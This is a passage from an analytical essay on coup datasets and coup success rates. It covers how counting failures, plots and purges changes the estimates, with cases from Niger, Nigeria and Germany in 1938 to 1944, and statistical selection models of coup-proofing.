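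This is only mildly reassuring. The test compares regions and decades, but the observed success rate depends on whether failures go missing more often than successes, which Powell and Thyne did not test. The test also covers only events already on one of the 14 lists. If a few soldiers tried to storm a radio station in 1955 and no researcher ever heard of it, the event can't be counted as unverifiable. So the low figure for the 1950s might mean that coverage was good, or that the decade's obscure failures never made it onto any of the lists.

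Two lists of African coups that cover roughly the same places and years have almost the same number of successes but differ on failures. Patrick McGowan's *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003) counts 80 successes and 108 failures in sub-Saharan Africa. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023), co-written by John Chin of the Colpus team, reports that Colpus has 83 successes and 89 failures for the whole of Africa from 1958 to 2001. McGowan has 19 more failures despite leaving out North Africa, so his success rate is 43%, compared with 48% in Colpus.

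Some of McGowan's extra failures may reflect looser rules. Powell and Thyne checked 199 of his events and rejected 45, about 18% of which were assassination attempts. But the pattern is what one would expect if successes are easy to find and the number of recorded failures depends on how hard researchers look and what they count as a coup attempt.

### How plots change the denominator

Including plots changes the rate much more. McGowan and the Cline Center both list plots, so readers can calculate the rate with or without them. The West African figures come from McGowan's later *Coups and Conflict in West Africa, 1955-2004*.

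| Data | Successes | Failed attempts | Plots | Success among attempts | Success among all events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cline Center, worldwide, 1945 to early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 53.6% | 40.7% |
| McGowan, sub-Saharan Africa, 1956–2001 | 80 | 108 | 139 | 42.6% | 24.5% |
| McGowan, West Africa, 1955–2004 | 44 | 43 | at least 82 | 50.6% | at most 26.0% |

Including plots lowers the coup success rate in the Cline Center's data by 13 percentage points and in McGowan's data for sub-Saharan Africa by 18. It nearly halves McGowan's rate for West Africa.

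The size of the drop depends on how many plots the researchers found. For every 100 attempts, the Cline Center records 32 plots, while McGowan records 74 in sub-Saharan Africa and 94 in West Africa. African officers may have plotted more, or their governments may have announced more plots, but McGowan also searched a single region for decades. If the Cline Center had found plots worldwide at his sub-Saharan rate, its success rate among all events would be about 31% instead of 41%. None of these figures is therefore a good estimate of how often plots succeed, and the true share is probably lower.

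McGowan's two success rates for attempts alone differ by eight percentage points, and a difference in definitions can't explain the gap. His wider count includes most of the West African coups, so the success rate in the rest of sub-Saharan Africa must have been only a little over one third.

### What turns up when researchers look again

As the Cline Center has searched further, it has added mostly failed attempts and conspiracies to its dataset. Between the version that ended in 2023 and the one that runs to early 2026, the number of events rose from 1,000 to 1,161. Successes increased by 29, failed attempts by 56 and conspiracies by 76. Successes made up 18% of the additions, compared with 44% of the earlier list. Among attempts, the success rate fell from 55.7% to 53.6%.

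Most of this growth came from other researchers' records. The Cline Center found 66 of the events among those that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 in Colpus. The other 48 came from its ordinary annual reviews. Powell and Thyne had deliberately excluded plots, so their discards were bound to contain many, which exaggerates the contrast. Even so, failed attempts outnumbered successes among the additions by almost two to one.

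Several coup datasets put the success rate near one half, but they are partly copies of each other. Powell and Thyne used an earlier version of Marshall and Marshall's list as one of their 14 starting points. Marshall and Marshall checked their list against Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added some cases. The Cline Center built its first version partly from Marshall and Marshall's data and later added events from Powell and Thyne. A failed coup that newspapers did not report in 1962 is probably missing from all of these lists.

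### Attempts and success rates over time

Colpus gives the clearest picture of change over time. The counts below are worldwide and come from *African coups in the COVID-19 era*.

| Period | Attempts | Attempts per year | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1958–1989 | 355 | 11.1 | 183 | 51.5% |
| 1990–2001 | 82 | 6.8 | 32 | 39.0% |
| 2002–2019 | 52 | 2.9 | 27 | 51.9% |
| 2020–2022 | 12 | 4.0 | 8 | 66.7% |

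Across all four periods, 250 of 501 attempts (49.9%) succeeded, the same rate as in Powell and Thyne's list. More than 70% of the attempts took place before 1990, so the well-known success rate of about 50% mostly reflects Cold War coups.

Attempts fell by almost three-quarters between the first period and the third, while the success rate hardly changed. This fits both Capozza's observation and the simple threshold model.

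The 1990s fit less well, with 32 successes in 82 attempts. If every attempt had even odds, the chance of a count that low would be about 3%, so the dip is probably not just luck. McGowan also found that the success rate in sub-Saharan Africa declined. The Wilson Quarterly's *King Coup* gives his figures for 1985 to 2001 as 21 successes and 41 failures, or 34%, which implies about 47% for the years before. Powell and Thyne see a decline from around 1980 until the turn of the century, then a jump, with 12 of 18 attempts succeeding from 2003 to 2010.

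Better news coverage could produce a dip like this by catching more small failures, but coverage presumably did not get worse after 2001, when the rate recovered. GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* (2022) attributes part of the long-run decline to the superpowers' fading interest in backing coups. Another possible explanation for the dip is that officers in the early 1990s still expected foreign support, so they overrated their chances and failed more often. This is a guess, and none of the coup lists record what plotters expected.

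GZERO Media concluded in early 2022 that coups had become rarer and less successful over recent decades. At about the same time, Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* reported, using Powell and Thyne's data, that there were five successful coups in 2021, the most since 1999. There were no more than two in any year from 2015 to 2020. Coups were rarer than in the 1960s, but they had recently surged. The claim that they had become less successful is true of the 1990s, but it was out of date by 2022 according to Colpus's figures.

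Eleven of the 12 attempts in the 2020 to 2022 surge took place in Africa, compared with 36% of attempts during the Cold War. The other was in Myanmar. This shift alone should have had little effect on the success rate, which was 51.5% in Africa and about 49% elsewhere in Powell and Thyne's data up to 2010. The recent attempts were also concentrated in poor countries with a history of coups. No country with a GDP per person above $6,000 had one in those three years, so there are practically no recent cases for estimating a base rate for rich, stable countries.

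Eight successes in 12 attempts may not mean that plotters' prospects improved. If each attempt had an even chance of success, a result at least that good would happen about 19% of the time. The 67% success rate also depends on a few contestable decisions about what to count. Colpus counts a success in Chad in April 2021, when rebels killed President Idriss Déby and the army installed his son instead of the constitutional successor. GZERO Media left Chad out of its list of that year's military takeovers, and without Chad the rate is 64%. In São Tomé and Príncipe, a former prime minister dismissed the alleged attempt of November 2022 as an "invention" by the government. If he was right and Chad still counts, the rate is 73%.

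Data for the years since 2022 are patchier. Soldiers overthrew the governments of Niger and Gabon in 2023, and an elite unit seized power in Madagascar in October 2025. Zúñiga's attempt in Bolivia failed in 2024. Noon Post counts at least ten successful and seven failed coups in the wave that began in 2020, most of them in Africa's "Coup Belt". That would be a success rate of 59%, but a news tally is likely to miss failures. The sample is also small: if each attempt had an even chance of success, 17 attempts would produce at least ten successes almost a third of the time.

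Researchers also make mistakes when they code events quickly. The Cline Center wrongly labelled an event in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025 as a conspiracy in data it released in February 2026. It corrected the label a week after the release.

### The unsettled case of Niger

General Abdourahamane Tiani's government remained in power after the rebellion in Niger on 29 August 2026, as allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026) reported, but it is less clear whether the rebellion was a coup attempt. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) followed state media in describing an attack by hundreds of disaffected soldiers. Three days after the shooting, Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) argued that the events went far beyond a barracks protest but public evidence did not yet establish an organised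 plan to take power.

An earlier incident in Niger was easier to classify. In 2025, the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou writes in allAfrica, soldiers at a remote garrison in Termit mutinied over poor living conditions and shortages, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. They defied their commanders but made no move against Tiani, so the episode is a mutiny under Powell and Thyne's rules. The soldiers in Niamey fought near the presidential palace, so their action reads more naturally as a coup attempt. But if they had won, hardly anyone would have asked whether they meant to take power, so excluding cases because of doubts about intent mostly removes failures from the record.

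When Powell and Thyne tentatively added the case, they also said they would make "substantial revisions" to their data in the coming weeks. In November 2026 their page still carried the note from 29 August, listed the outcome in Niger as pending, and showed no sign of the revisions. One more failure would lower their success rate only from 49.9% to 49.8%, but the revisions could change it more. If they add as many successes and failed attempts as the Cline Center's revisions did, the rate will fall to about 47.6%.

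## Plots stopped or abandoned before launch

The fighting in Niamey killed soldiers and was reported in the news, so researchers can at least argue about how to classify it. A plot that ends before anyone acts may leave no evidence. Outsiders learn of it only if the ruler punishes somebody, a trial takes place, a plotter tells the story later, or the regime falls and historians can read its files. These sources miss many real plots. Purges and trials also suggest plots that never existed.

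### Purges as evidence of plots

A ruler's removal of a popular general may not mean that the general was plotting a coup. Many scholars have argued that rulers purge their armies when a coup looks likely, but *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) argues that rulers tend to avoid purges at such times, because purging a strong rival can provoke the coup they fear. In 1999, for example, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Within 17 hours the army had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

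Sudduth's model has two periods. The ruler first chooses the scale of a purge, c. His officers can respond with an immediate coup, which has a chance of success p₁, or they can wait. Without a purge, their chance in the second period would be p₂, but the purge cuts it to p₂/(1 + c). They will put up with the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off than acting now, which means that

c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1

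Suppose the officers have a 10% chance of a successful coup today and expect a 40% chance next year. The ruler can purge them until next year's chance is also 10% without giving them a reason to act today. This benefits him because weaker officers cost less to buy off later. But if their chance is 40% in both years, even a small purge makes acting now better than waiting, so he doesn't purge them.

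To test this, Sudduth collected news reports on 438 leaders of 111 dictatorships from 1969 to 2003, and found military purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Leaders who have just taken power in a coup are a useful test because they have shown that enough soldiers support them to make other officers hesitate to challenge them for a while. For about three years these leaders were less likely than others to lose power in a coup, and for about six years they were more likely to purge. Leaders who came to power in other ways purged least at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest. Rulers were also more likely to purge, and to remove more senior officers, when their estimated risk of losing power in a coup was low for their country.

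The model concerns the chance that a coup would succeed if officers tried one, but the data in this last test measure the chance that a coup removes the leader in a given year, which also depends on whether anyone tries. In these data, a year when officers were content would look much the same as a year when they were angry but weak.

If Sudduth is right, a purge is poor evidence of a plot. Suppose officers are plotting in 10% of years. If rulers purge in half of those years and in 5% of the others, learning of a purge raises the probability of a plot from 10% to 53%. But if rulers purge mainly when they feel safe, they might do so in 12% of years with a plot and 10% of years without one. Learning of a purge then raises the probability only to 12%.

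The purge data don't show whether the victims had plotted. Sudduth counted an officer's removal as a purge if he was popular enough to be a threat or opposed the ruler's policies, or if the ruler suspected him of planning a coup. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers may also lump purges together with ordinary personnel reshuffles.

Purges timed in this way also remove officers with a 10% chance of success while leaving the most dangerous rivals, those with a 40% chance, in place. The weaker officers probably wouldn't have acted at such poor odds, so purging them prevents few failed attempts this year. But it also takes away the 40% chance they would have had next year, and so may prevent a promising coup that won't appear in any coup list.

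### Why rulers turn on their allies

Roessler (2011) argues in *The Enemy Within* that in many African regimes, several factions share control of the army and police, and none can be sure that the others won't strike first. As the threat from inside grows, the ruler removes his rivals, often along ethnic lines. Roessler combined data on which ethnic groups held power in sub-Saharan Africa with new data on the ethnicity of people behind coups and rebellions. He found that rulers were significantly more likely to exclude their former co-conspirators' ethnic groups than other groups in the government.

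Rulers who excluded their former co-conspirators from power faced fewer coups but a higher risk of civil war. In the first three years after exclusion, these co-conspirators and members of their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had shared power. That comparison may exaggerate the effect of exclusion, since rulers presumably exclude the groups they already expect to cause trouble. But it suggests that some people who might have attempted a coup start an insurgency instead, which Powell and Thyne's coup dataset doesn't include.

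Roessler and Sudduth both expect a new ruler to purge his accomplices early, so early purges don't show which of them is right. Roessler treats a purge as a sign that the risk of a coup is high, while Sudduth treats it as a sign that the risk is low. The low risk of a second coup in a new leader's first years favours Sudduth, but it could also be a result of the purges. Sudduth's model rules this out by assuming that purges take time to work. That seems reasonable for dismissals, since a dismissed officer still has friends in the barracks, but less so for mass arrests.

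*To Purge or Not to Purge* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) covers 572 members of the ruling bodies of 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020, including the Soviet Politburo and Chile's military junta. Dictators purged 91 of them. They purged 32% of the members who held seats when the regime began (46 of about 145) and 11% of those who joined later (45 of about 427). Founding members tend to have their own followers and to know one another from the struggle for power, which makes them more dangerous to the dictator.

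It should also make them harder to purge, if Sudduth is right. Goldring and Matthews reply that dictators know more than their colleagues and can choose when to act, and that the colleagues compete for the vacancy instead of defending the victim. The two studies are compatible if a ruler targets his strongest rivals but waits until they are temporarily weak. Goldring and Matthews can't test this because their data don't track how each member's position changed over time. Their sample also isn't random, and 160 of the 572 people in it are from the Soviet Union, though the result holds when they drop any one of the 16 bodies. In *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (2023), a later study of leaders who took power in coups, Goldring and Matthews again explain the choice of victims by what the dictator would gain or lose, so he may have good reason to remove a colleague who has not plotted anything.

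Purges can also cause plots. President Agostinho Neto of Angola expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, from the Politburo in the 1970s but left him free while an investigation continued. Alves then organised a coup, which failed. In Equatorial Guinea, Francisco Macías Nguema reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew Teodoro Obiang, the deputy defence minister, feared that he would be next and overthrew him in 1979. A purge shortly before a coup therefore does not show that the ruler had discovered a plot, because the purge may have prompted it.

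### Trials and invented plots

Treason trials can provide details of an alleged plot, since prosecutors have to name the plotters and describe a plan. These details may be unreliable because the government bringing the case often controls the court, and some regimes invent plots, as Kebschull warned in 1994.

In 1995 Nigeria's military ruler, Sani Abacha, imprisoned Olusegun Obasanjo, a former head of state, over an alleged plot that many Nigerians call the "phantom coup". Obasanjo left prison after Abacha died in 1998 and won the presidency in 1999.

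In most cases, it is harder to tell whether the alleged plot was real. Saudi Arabia arrested Mohammed bin Nayef, a former crown prince, in March 2020 and charged him with treason. Political Violence at Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* notes that this cleared the way for Mohammed bin Salman to succeed his father. A convenient charge may still be true, because the powerful rivals a ruler would most like to frame are also the people most able to plot against him.

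Reports on two trials, in Mali and Guinea, don't let an outsider tell whether the alleged plots existed. In Mali, six associates of a president whom the army removed in 2021 went on trial in July 2026 after nearly five years in detention. *Six Allies of Mali's Former Transitional President Bah N'Daw Face Trial* (Boechat, 2026) reports that the charge was "attempted conspiracy against the Government" but that the authorities had not publicly explained what the six were alleged to have done. The defendants deny the charge, and their lawyers allege torture and a political motive. In Guinea, two men on trial over an alleged coup plot also deny it, and a man whom one of them blames has not appeared in court, according to *Guinea Coup Plot Defendants Deny Charges* (Diarra, 2026).

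Even when there was certainly a plot, the list of people punished is a poor guide to who took part. Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019) argue in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* that a failed coup gives the ruler a pretext to remove opponents who had nothing to do with it. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin point out in *The Rush To Personalize* that he may also miss some who took part. After some of Muammar Gaddafi's colleagues attempted a coup in 1975, he cut Libya's ruling council from twelve members to five. That doesn't show that the other seven had all plotted, or that the remaining five were loyal.

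A recorded plot may therefore be a serious plan that the government stopped, an idea that the plotters had already dropped, or a fiction. Only the first two belong in a count of plots, and only the first is evidence of how well the government detects them. If half of the Cline Center's 281 recorded plots were fictions, removing them would raise successes from 41% to 46% of its events. If all 281 were real and the Center had missed another 281, adding those would lower the share to 33%.

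### The German officers, 1938 to 1944

One of the best-documented abandoned plots is the plan by German officers to overthrow Adolf Hitler in 1938. That summer Hitler was preparing to attack Czechoslovakia, and several senior officers thought Britain and France would fight and Germany would lose. Franz Halder, the new chief of the army general staff, was to give the signal for a coup once Hitler ordered the invasion. Erwin von Witzleben, who commanded the Berlin military district, would supply troops to occupy the capital, and a raiding party would seize Hitler in his chancellery. The plotters also sent messages to London urging Britain to stand firm. They expected soldiers and the public to accept a coup only if Hitler was about to drag them into a major war.

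On 28 September 1938 Hitler agreed to a conference in Munich, where Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland without a fight. The plotters still had the same troops, but they gave up because Hitler had just triumphed and the order to invade Czechoslovakia never came. The Gestapo learned of the plan only in 1944.

Historians know about the plan because Germany lost the war. The Gestapo's later investigations left records, and a few survivors described the plot, including Halder and the official Hans Bernd Gisevius, who published a memoir in 1946. The regime had executed Witzleben and Hans Oster, the intelligence officer who did much of the organising, so they left no postwar accounts. The survivors had reasons to make the plot sound more advanced than it was. Halder later helped plan the invasion of the Soviet Union, and a record of resistance was valuable to him in Allied captivity.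 It remains uncertain whether he would have given the signal.

Halder had another opportunity in November 1939, when he and others considered a coup to prevent an offensive in the west. On 5 November Hitler raged at the army's commander-in-chief about the defeatist spirit at army headquarters. Halder feared that Hitler had discovered the plot, so he had incriminating papers destroyed. Hitler hadn't discovered it, and the government arrested nobody, but fear of detection ended the plot, so it doesn't fit neatly under either "stopped" or "abandoned".

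Later plotters got further. On 13 March 1943 Henning von Tresckow and Fabian von Schlabrendorff smuggled a bomb disguised as bottles of liqueur onto Hitler's plane, while allies in Berlin waited to take over. It didn't explode, and Schlabrendorff retrieved the parcel the next day. Eight days later Rudolf-Christoph von Gersdorff carried explosives to an exhibition in Berlin, intending to blow himself up beside Hitler. Hitler left too soon, and Gersdorff defused the device. On 15 July 1944 Claus von Stauffenberg took a bomb to Hitler's headquarters, and his allies in Berlin put troops on alert. When he couldn't set it off, they claimed the alert was an exercise.

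Stauffenberg's bomb exploded on 20 July, but Hitler survived. The conspirators in Berlin issued orders to take control of the capital, and the coup collapsed that night.

None of the coup lists goes back this far, but their rules suggest how they would treat these events.

| Event | Powell and Thyne | Marshall and Marshall | Cline Center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan of September 1938 | Not counted, as nobody made an overt move | Probably not counted, as officials neither stopped nor alleged it | Probably a conspiracy, if coders accept post-war accounts |
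| Bomb on Hitler's plane, March 1943 | Doubtful, as the move was real but hidden | Doubtful | Conspiracy or failed attempt |
| Troop alert, 15 July 1944 | Doubtful, as it looked like an exercise | Doubtful | Conspiracy or failed attempt |
| Bomb and coup, 20 July 1944 | Failed attempt | Failed attempt | Failed attempt |

Powell and Thyne's rules would certainly count only one of these events, while a historian could count six or more failures between 1938 and 1944. Many of the same people took part throughout, so this could be one long conspiracy or half a dozen separate plots. A dataset of conspiracies would show a much lower success rate if its coders split such conspiracies into separate plots.

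The failure in 1944 also doesn't show how the 1938 plan would have turned out. In 1938 the plotters included the general who commanded the troops around Berlin. In 1944 they relied heavily on units following emergency orders without knowing that the orders came from conspirators. The plotters went ahead partly because waiting had become much worse, as Germany was losing the war and the police were arresting their associates. Tresckow sent word that the attempt must go ahead at any cost, even if it failed, to show the world that the resistance had dared to act. Strategic selection therefore doesn't always favor the plots most likely to succeed. In this case the plotters dropped a plan that may have had a fair chance and launched one that some of them expected to fail.

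### Nigeria's alleged plot of 2025

In late September 2025, Nigerian authorities arrested a group of serving and retired officers. When the news broke in October, the military called the arrests part of a "routine internal process" to maintain discipline. It later acknowledged that it was investigating a plot to overthrow President Bola Tinubu. Many Nigerians dismissed the plot as a ruse, according to Premium Times' *Coup Series Round-Up* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's 16-part investigation.

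The military's initial account is some evidence that the plot was real, because a government that invents a plot to discredit its enemies wants people to hear about it. The account also suggests that governments may hide real plots that make their armies look disloyal, which would be another source of error in counts of plots.

Premium Times drew on about 7,400 pages of investigators' records, including bank records, private messages, hotel records and statements by suspects. The alleged leader, Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, had missed promotion to brigadier general in 2023 and 2024. Premium Times' *How Alleged Coup Leader's Hidden Motivation Led Him Into Arrest Trap* (2026) reports that he told investigators he began rallying support for a coup in 2023. His career disappointments would have lowered the value of waiting, and so his threshold for acting. They also made him easy to catch, because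 the authorities could arrest him on 29 September 2025 when he went to what he thought was a meeting with the army chief about his promotion.

The plot may already have been falling apart before the arrests. A lieutenant colonel told investigators that he had lost confidence in it because of Ma'aji's relationships with women and reliance on clerics and spiritualists, according to Premium Times' *What Longtime Allies Reveal About Alleged Coup Leader's Life* (2026). Another participant dismissed Ma'aji as a "joker" who had failed to deliver the logistics. The group had spent about two years recruiting without acting. The arrests may have prevented a coup or ended a plan that would never have been carried out anyway. These accounts deserve some suspicion, though, because suspects have an obvious reason to tell investigators that they had lost interest.

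The charges against suspected coup plotters in Nigeria include treason, terrorism financing, money laundering and failure to disclose information (Mohammed, 2026, *30 witnesses to testify against suspected Nigerian coup plotters*). Punishing people for failing to disclose a plot makes recruiting riskier, because an officer who hears about a plot and stays silent can go to prison even if he refuses to join. If each person approached has an independent 5% chance of informing, a plotter who approaches five people has a 77% chance of keeping his secret, and one who approaches 20 has a 36% chance.

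In September 2026 the defence minister, Christopher Musa, said that the plot was genuine and that the plotters "went into it for money alone", according to Premium Times' *Coup Plot Real, Suspects Now On Trial, Says Defence Minister* (2026). The claim about money fits poorly with Ma'aji's handwritten notes, which propose reviewing soldiers' pay and the removal of petrol subsidies, though a plotter might write down noble aims whatever his real motives.

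Prosecutors have brought cases before both a court martial and a civilian court. NigerianEye's *Alleged Coup Trial* (2026) reports that on 30 September the court martial again postponed its ruling on whether the suspects' statements are admissible, to 5 October. There was apparently still no verdict in early December. Acquittals wouldn't prove that the government had invented the plot, because a court can reject a true confession if investigators obtained it improperly. The bank records and private messages don't depend on what anyone said in custody. If they are authentic, the plot is unlikely to be a complete fabrication, though they may not show how close Ma'aji came to acting.

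## Statistical models of who attempts a coup and who succeeds

Researchers can rarely count abandoned plots, but they can count years without a coup attempt. They use statistical models to compare those years with years that had one, and then to compare successful attempts with failed ones.

If plotters respond to their odds, as in the simple threshold model, anything that makes coups harder should reduce the number of attempts much more than the success rate. Higher pay, which makes waiting more attractive, should make attempts rarer but more successful. But if plotters ignored their odds, a new presidential guard would defeat many coups without reducing the number of attempts.

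| Change | If plotters respond to their odds | If plotters ignore their odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coups become harder | Far fewer attempts, slightly lower success rate | As many attempts, much lower success rate |
| Waiting becomes more attractive | Fewer attempts, higher success rate | Fewer attempts, same success rate |

### How a selection model works

A researcher who compared only successful and failed coup attempts could easily conclude that presidential guards are useless, because the data would not include the plotters the guards deterred.

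A selection model tries to solve this by estimating two equations together. The first concerns whether anyone attempts a coup in a given country and year:

attempt if A + u > 0

Here A is the part that the researcher can predict from measured factors, such as army funding or the number of years since the last coup. Everything else goes into u, including a private quarrel between the president and a general. The second equation has the same form but applies only where there was an attempt:

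success if B + v > 0

The usual version for yes-or-no outcomes is a pair of probit equations, which assume that u and v each follow a bell curve. The correlation between u and v, called rho (ρ), runs from −1 to 1. Rho reflects what plotters know and the researcher doesn't. If officers notice that the presidential guard has gone unpaid for months, they are more likely both to attempt a coup and to succeed, so u and v rise together and rho is positive. If unmeasured desperation drives people into hopeless attempts, rho is negative.

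The chance that an attempt would succeed in a randomly chosen country-year depends heavily on rho. Suppose that attempts occur in 4% of country-years, which is about the real figure, and that half of them succeed. If rho is zero, the chance in a randomly chosen country-year is also 50%. With the bell curves, it is about 26% if rho is 0.3 and about 14% if rho is 0.5.

Estimating rho is hard because nobody can observe how coups that were never attempted would have turned out. The model needs at least one variable that affects whether people attempt a coup but has no direct effect on whether they succeed. Suppose astrologers in some countries, chosen at random, told every plotter that the stars favoured him, and attempts there became more common. If the success rate fell, the extra attempts must have had worse odds than the usual ones, and the size of the fall would show how selective plotters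 normally are. If the success rate stayed the same, rho would be close to zero.

Real coup data contain no variable that clearly affects whether plotters act without also affecting whether they succeed. Most things that discourage plotters, such as a larger guard, do so by worsening their odds. Things that change only the value of the prize or of waiting are better candidates. For example, the pressure on coup leaders to hold elections after the Cold War, which Goemans and Marinov studied, made power less valuable without strengthening the ruler's guard. But this pressure may also affect the odds, since soldiers who expect donors to punish a coup may be quicker to resist it. Without a suitable variable, the estimate of rho depends on the assumed shape of the bell curves, and there is little reason to trust that shape in the extreme cases where coups happen.

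### What Powell found about money and rival forces

In his 2012 dissertation, Powell set out to separate the causes of coup attempts from the causes of their success, which he believed nobody had yet done with a large sample of countries. He used data on 151 states from 1962 to 2008 and recorded whether each state had at least one overt attempt in each year. His main model covers 5,002 country-years, of which 231 had an attempt.

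He wanted to know whether coup-proofing worked. He used military spending per soldier as an indirect measure of soldiers' contentment, because pay cuts and forced retirements rarely make the international news. A country at the 20th percentile of spending had a 3.3% chance of a coup attempt in a given year, compared with 1.9% at the 80th percentile. From the lowest spending to the highest, the chance fell from 6.4% to 0.8%.

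Higher spending also went with a lower chance that an attempt would succeed. This goes against the simple threshold model, in which generous pay deters all but the most promising attempts. Powell, too, had expected better-funded armies to be better at seizing power once they tried. He suggests that contented soldiers are more willing to resist a coup by their colleagues. If so, higher pay both makes waiting more attractive and worsens the odds for anyone who acts. The success rate would fall only if the second effect were larger.

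The results for equipment fit the theory slightly better. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in armoured vehicles per soldier reduced the chance of an attempt by 31% and had no clear effect on success. Armoured vehicles may please the officers who command them, but they are also useful in a coup. This estimate is weak because the model with armoured vehicles covers the outcomes of only 49 attempts.

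The use of rival armed units, known as counterbalancing, had almost the opposite effect to the one that strategic selection predicts. Powell measured it by the paramilitaries' share of all armed personnel, the number of separate forces that can fight on the ground, and an older index that combines numbers of units and troops. None of these measures had a clear effect on coup attempts, but all three were associated with more failures. As each measure rose from its 20th to its 80th percentile, the chance of success fell by 31% for the first, from 77% to 22% for the second and from 69% to 36% for the third.

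The measures capture rather different things. A count of organisations gives Togo and Kenya the same value, because each had one paramilitary force able to fight on land. But Togo's force had 750 members and faced an army more than ten times its size, while Kenya's was a quarter of the army's size and reputedly able to crush it.

Zaire shows how much the distinction between plots and attempts matters. Spending per soldier rose from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975, and by 1980 the country ranked in the 90th percentile on two measures of rival forces. Steven Metz, writing for the US Army War College in 1996, concluded that these forces had kept coup attempts from succeeding but had not prevented them. Powell replies that Metz was counting plots that nobody put into action. Whether Mobutu's guards defeated coups or deterred them therefore depends on whether those plots count as attempts.

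Powell's estimate of the effect of poverty on coup attempts depended on whether his model included military spending. When he left spending out, moving from the 80th to the 20th percentile of income per person raised the chance of an attempt from 2.2% to 3.5%. Income had no clear effect once he included spending. Rich countries may have fewer coups partly because they can afford to keep their soldiers happy.

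The results on rival forces and success are statistically weak, because chance alone would produce each roughly 5% to 10% of the time. The main model uses the same listed variables for attempts and outcomes, so it has no obvious equivalent of the astrologers. The text describes a selection model, but the results tables give no estimate of rho and their notes describe logistic regressions. If the notes are right, the published figures don't correct for selection. Powell's journal article from the same year, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, covers 1961 to 2000 and concludes that generous funding and rival forces are "effective deterrents of coup activity". The dissertation found no clear reduction in attempts from rival forces, so it supports that conclusion about them only if "coup activity" includes success.

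### Do rival forces deter coups or defeat them?

Later studies disagree about which effect rival forces have. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argue that the relationship is U-shaped. Splitting an army makes it harder for soldiers to act together, but only up to about two equally strong organisations, after which the risk of a coup may rise again. Their data for 1975 to 1999 support this for attempts but not for outcomes. Fitting a straight line to a U-shaped relationship can easily show no effect, which might explain why Powell found none on attempts. It wouldn't explain why Powell found an effect on success and Böhmelt and Pilster didn't.

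On the falling side of the U, they find fewer attempts and no clear change in the success rate, which is close to what strategic selection predicts. The success rate may still have changed, though. Every study of this kind has thousands of country-years for estimating effects on attempts but only a few hundred attempts for estimating effects on success, so effects on success are harder to detect.

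*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) combined new data on state security forces with 16 case studies and found that rival forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed. This was mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist, and less because coordinating between forces was difficult. A guard whose members owe their jobs to the ruler will often fight for him even if the plotters have contacted every barracks. But according to Hamilton College's summary of the research, countries with rival forces did not have fewer coup attempts.

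De Bruin's 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, uses data on security forces in 100 countries, according to New Books Network. She finds that creating a new rival force raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, as The Strategy Bridge reports in *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. She argues that the new force breeds resentment in the army, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, who had earlier tested counterbalancing with rival forces along with many other possible causes of coups, was also unimpressed by its ability to prevent them.

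| Measure | Study | Attempts | Success of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending per soldier | Powell | Fewer | Lower |
| Armoured vehicles per soldier | Powell | Fewer, on weak evidence | No clear effect |
| Rival forces | Powell | No clear effect | Lower, on weak evidence |
| Rival forces | Böhmelt and Pilster | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then more | No clear effect |
| Rival forces | De Bruin | No fewer, and more just after a new force appears | Lower |
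| Purges | Powell | No clear effect | No clear effect |

A new guard that lowers plotters' odds of success can also make waiting worse for them. Officers lose money and status to the new force, and they may fear what the ruler will do once he no longer depends on them. Powell's and De Bruin's results therefore need not mean that plotters ignore their odds.

In the earlier Beta(1, 4) population, with V and C at 100 and s at zero, plotters act on about 6% of their opportunities, and 60% of their attempts succeed. If a new guard cuts the average chance of success from 20% to 10%, giving Beta(1, 9), and resentment and fear reduce s to −47, the threshold falls from 50% to about 27%. Plotters still act on about 6% of their opportunities, but only 34% of their attempts succeed. The guard seems to defeat coups without deterring any, even though every plotter judges his odds perfectly.

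Timing could add to this. In work on purges, Sudduth argued that officers who expect their chances of success to fall have a reason to act at once. A guard takes time to recruit and train, so the year after its creation may be the army's last good opportunity for a coup.

If the rulers in the most danger are the most likely to create a guard, countries with guards could have as many attempts as countries without them, even if each guard deterred some plotters. This problem is less serious for the finding on success. Dangerous armies should make attempts more successful, but Powell and De Bruin both found that attempts succeeded less often where rival forces existed. The claim that rival forces help defeat coups is therefore more believable than the claim that they fail to deter attempts.

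The answer may also depend on who is plotting. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa and distinguished elite officers from lower-ranking combat officers. The two groups have different incentives and opportunities. A captain, unlike a general, probably can't talk to the commander of the guard, so a single estimate for all plotters may not describe either group well.

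### Do plotters need a fifty-percent chance?

Political regimes differ far more in how often people attempt coups than in how often the attempts succeed. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups and on leaders who extend their own power illegally, argues that this is because plotters act only when they expect to win. In an earlier draft of the analysis, from 2024, which used Powell and Thyne's data, military regimes account for 5.6% of country-years but more than 22% of coup attempts, while dominant-party regimes account for 22.6% of country-years and 16.7% of attempts. An attempt is therefore about five times as likely in a given year under a military regime as under a dominant-party regime, yet the success rate is close to 50% across regime types.

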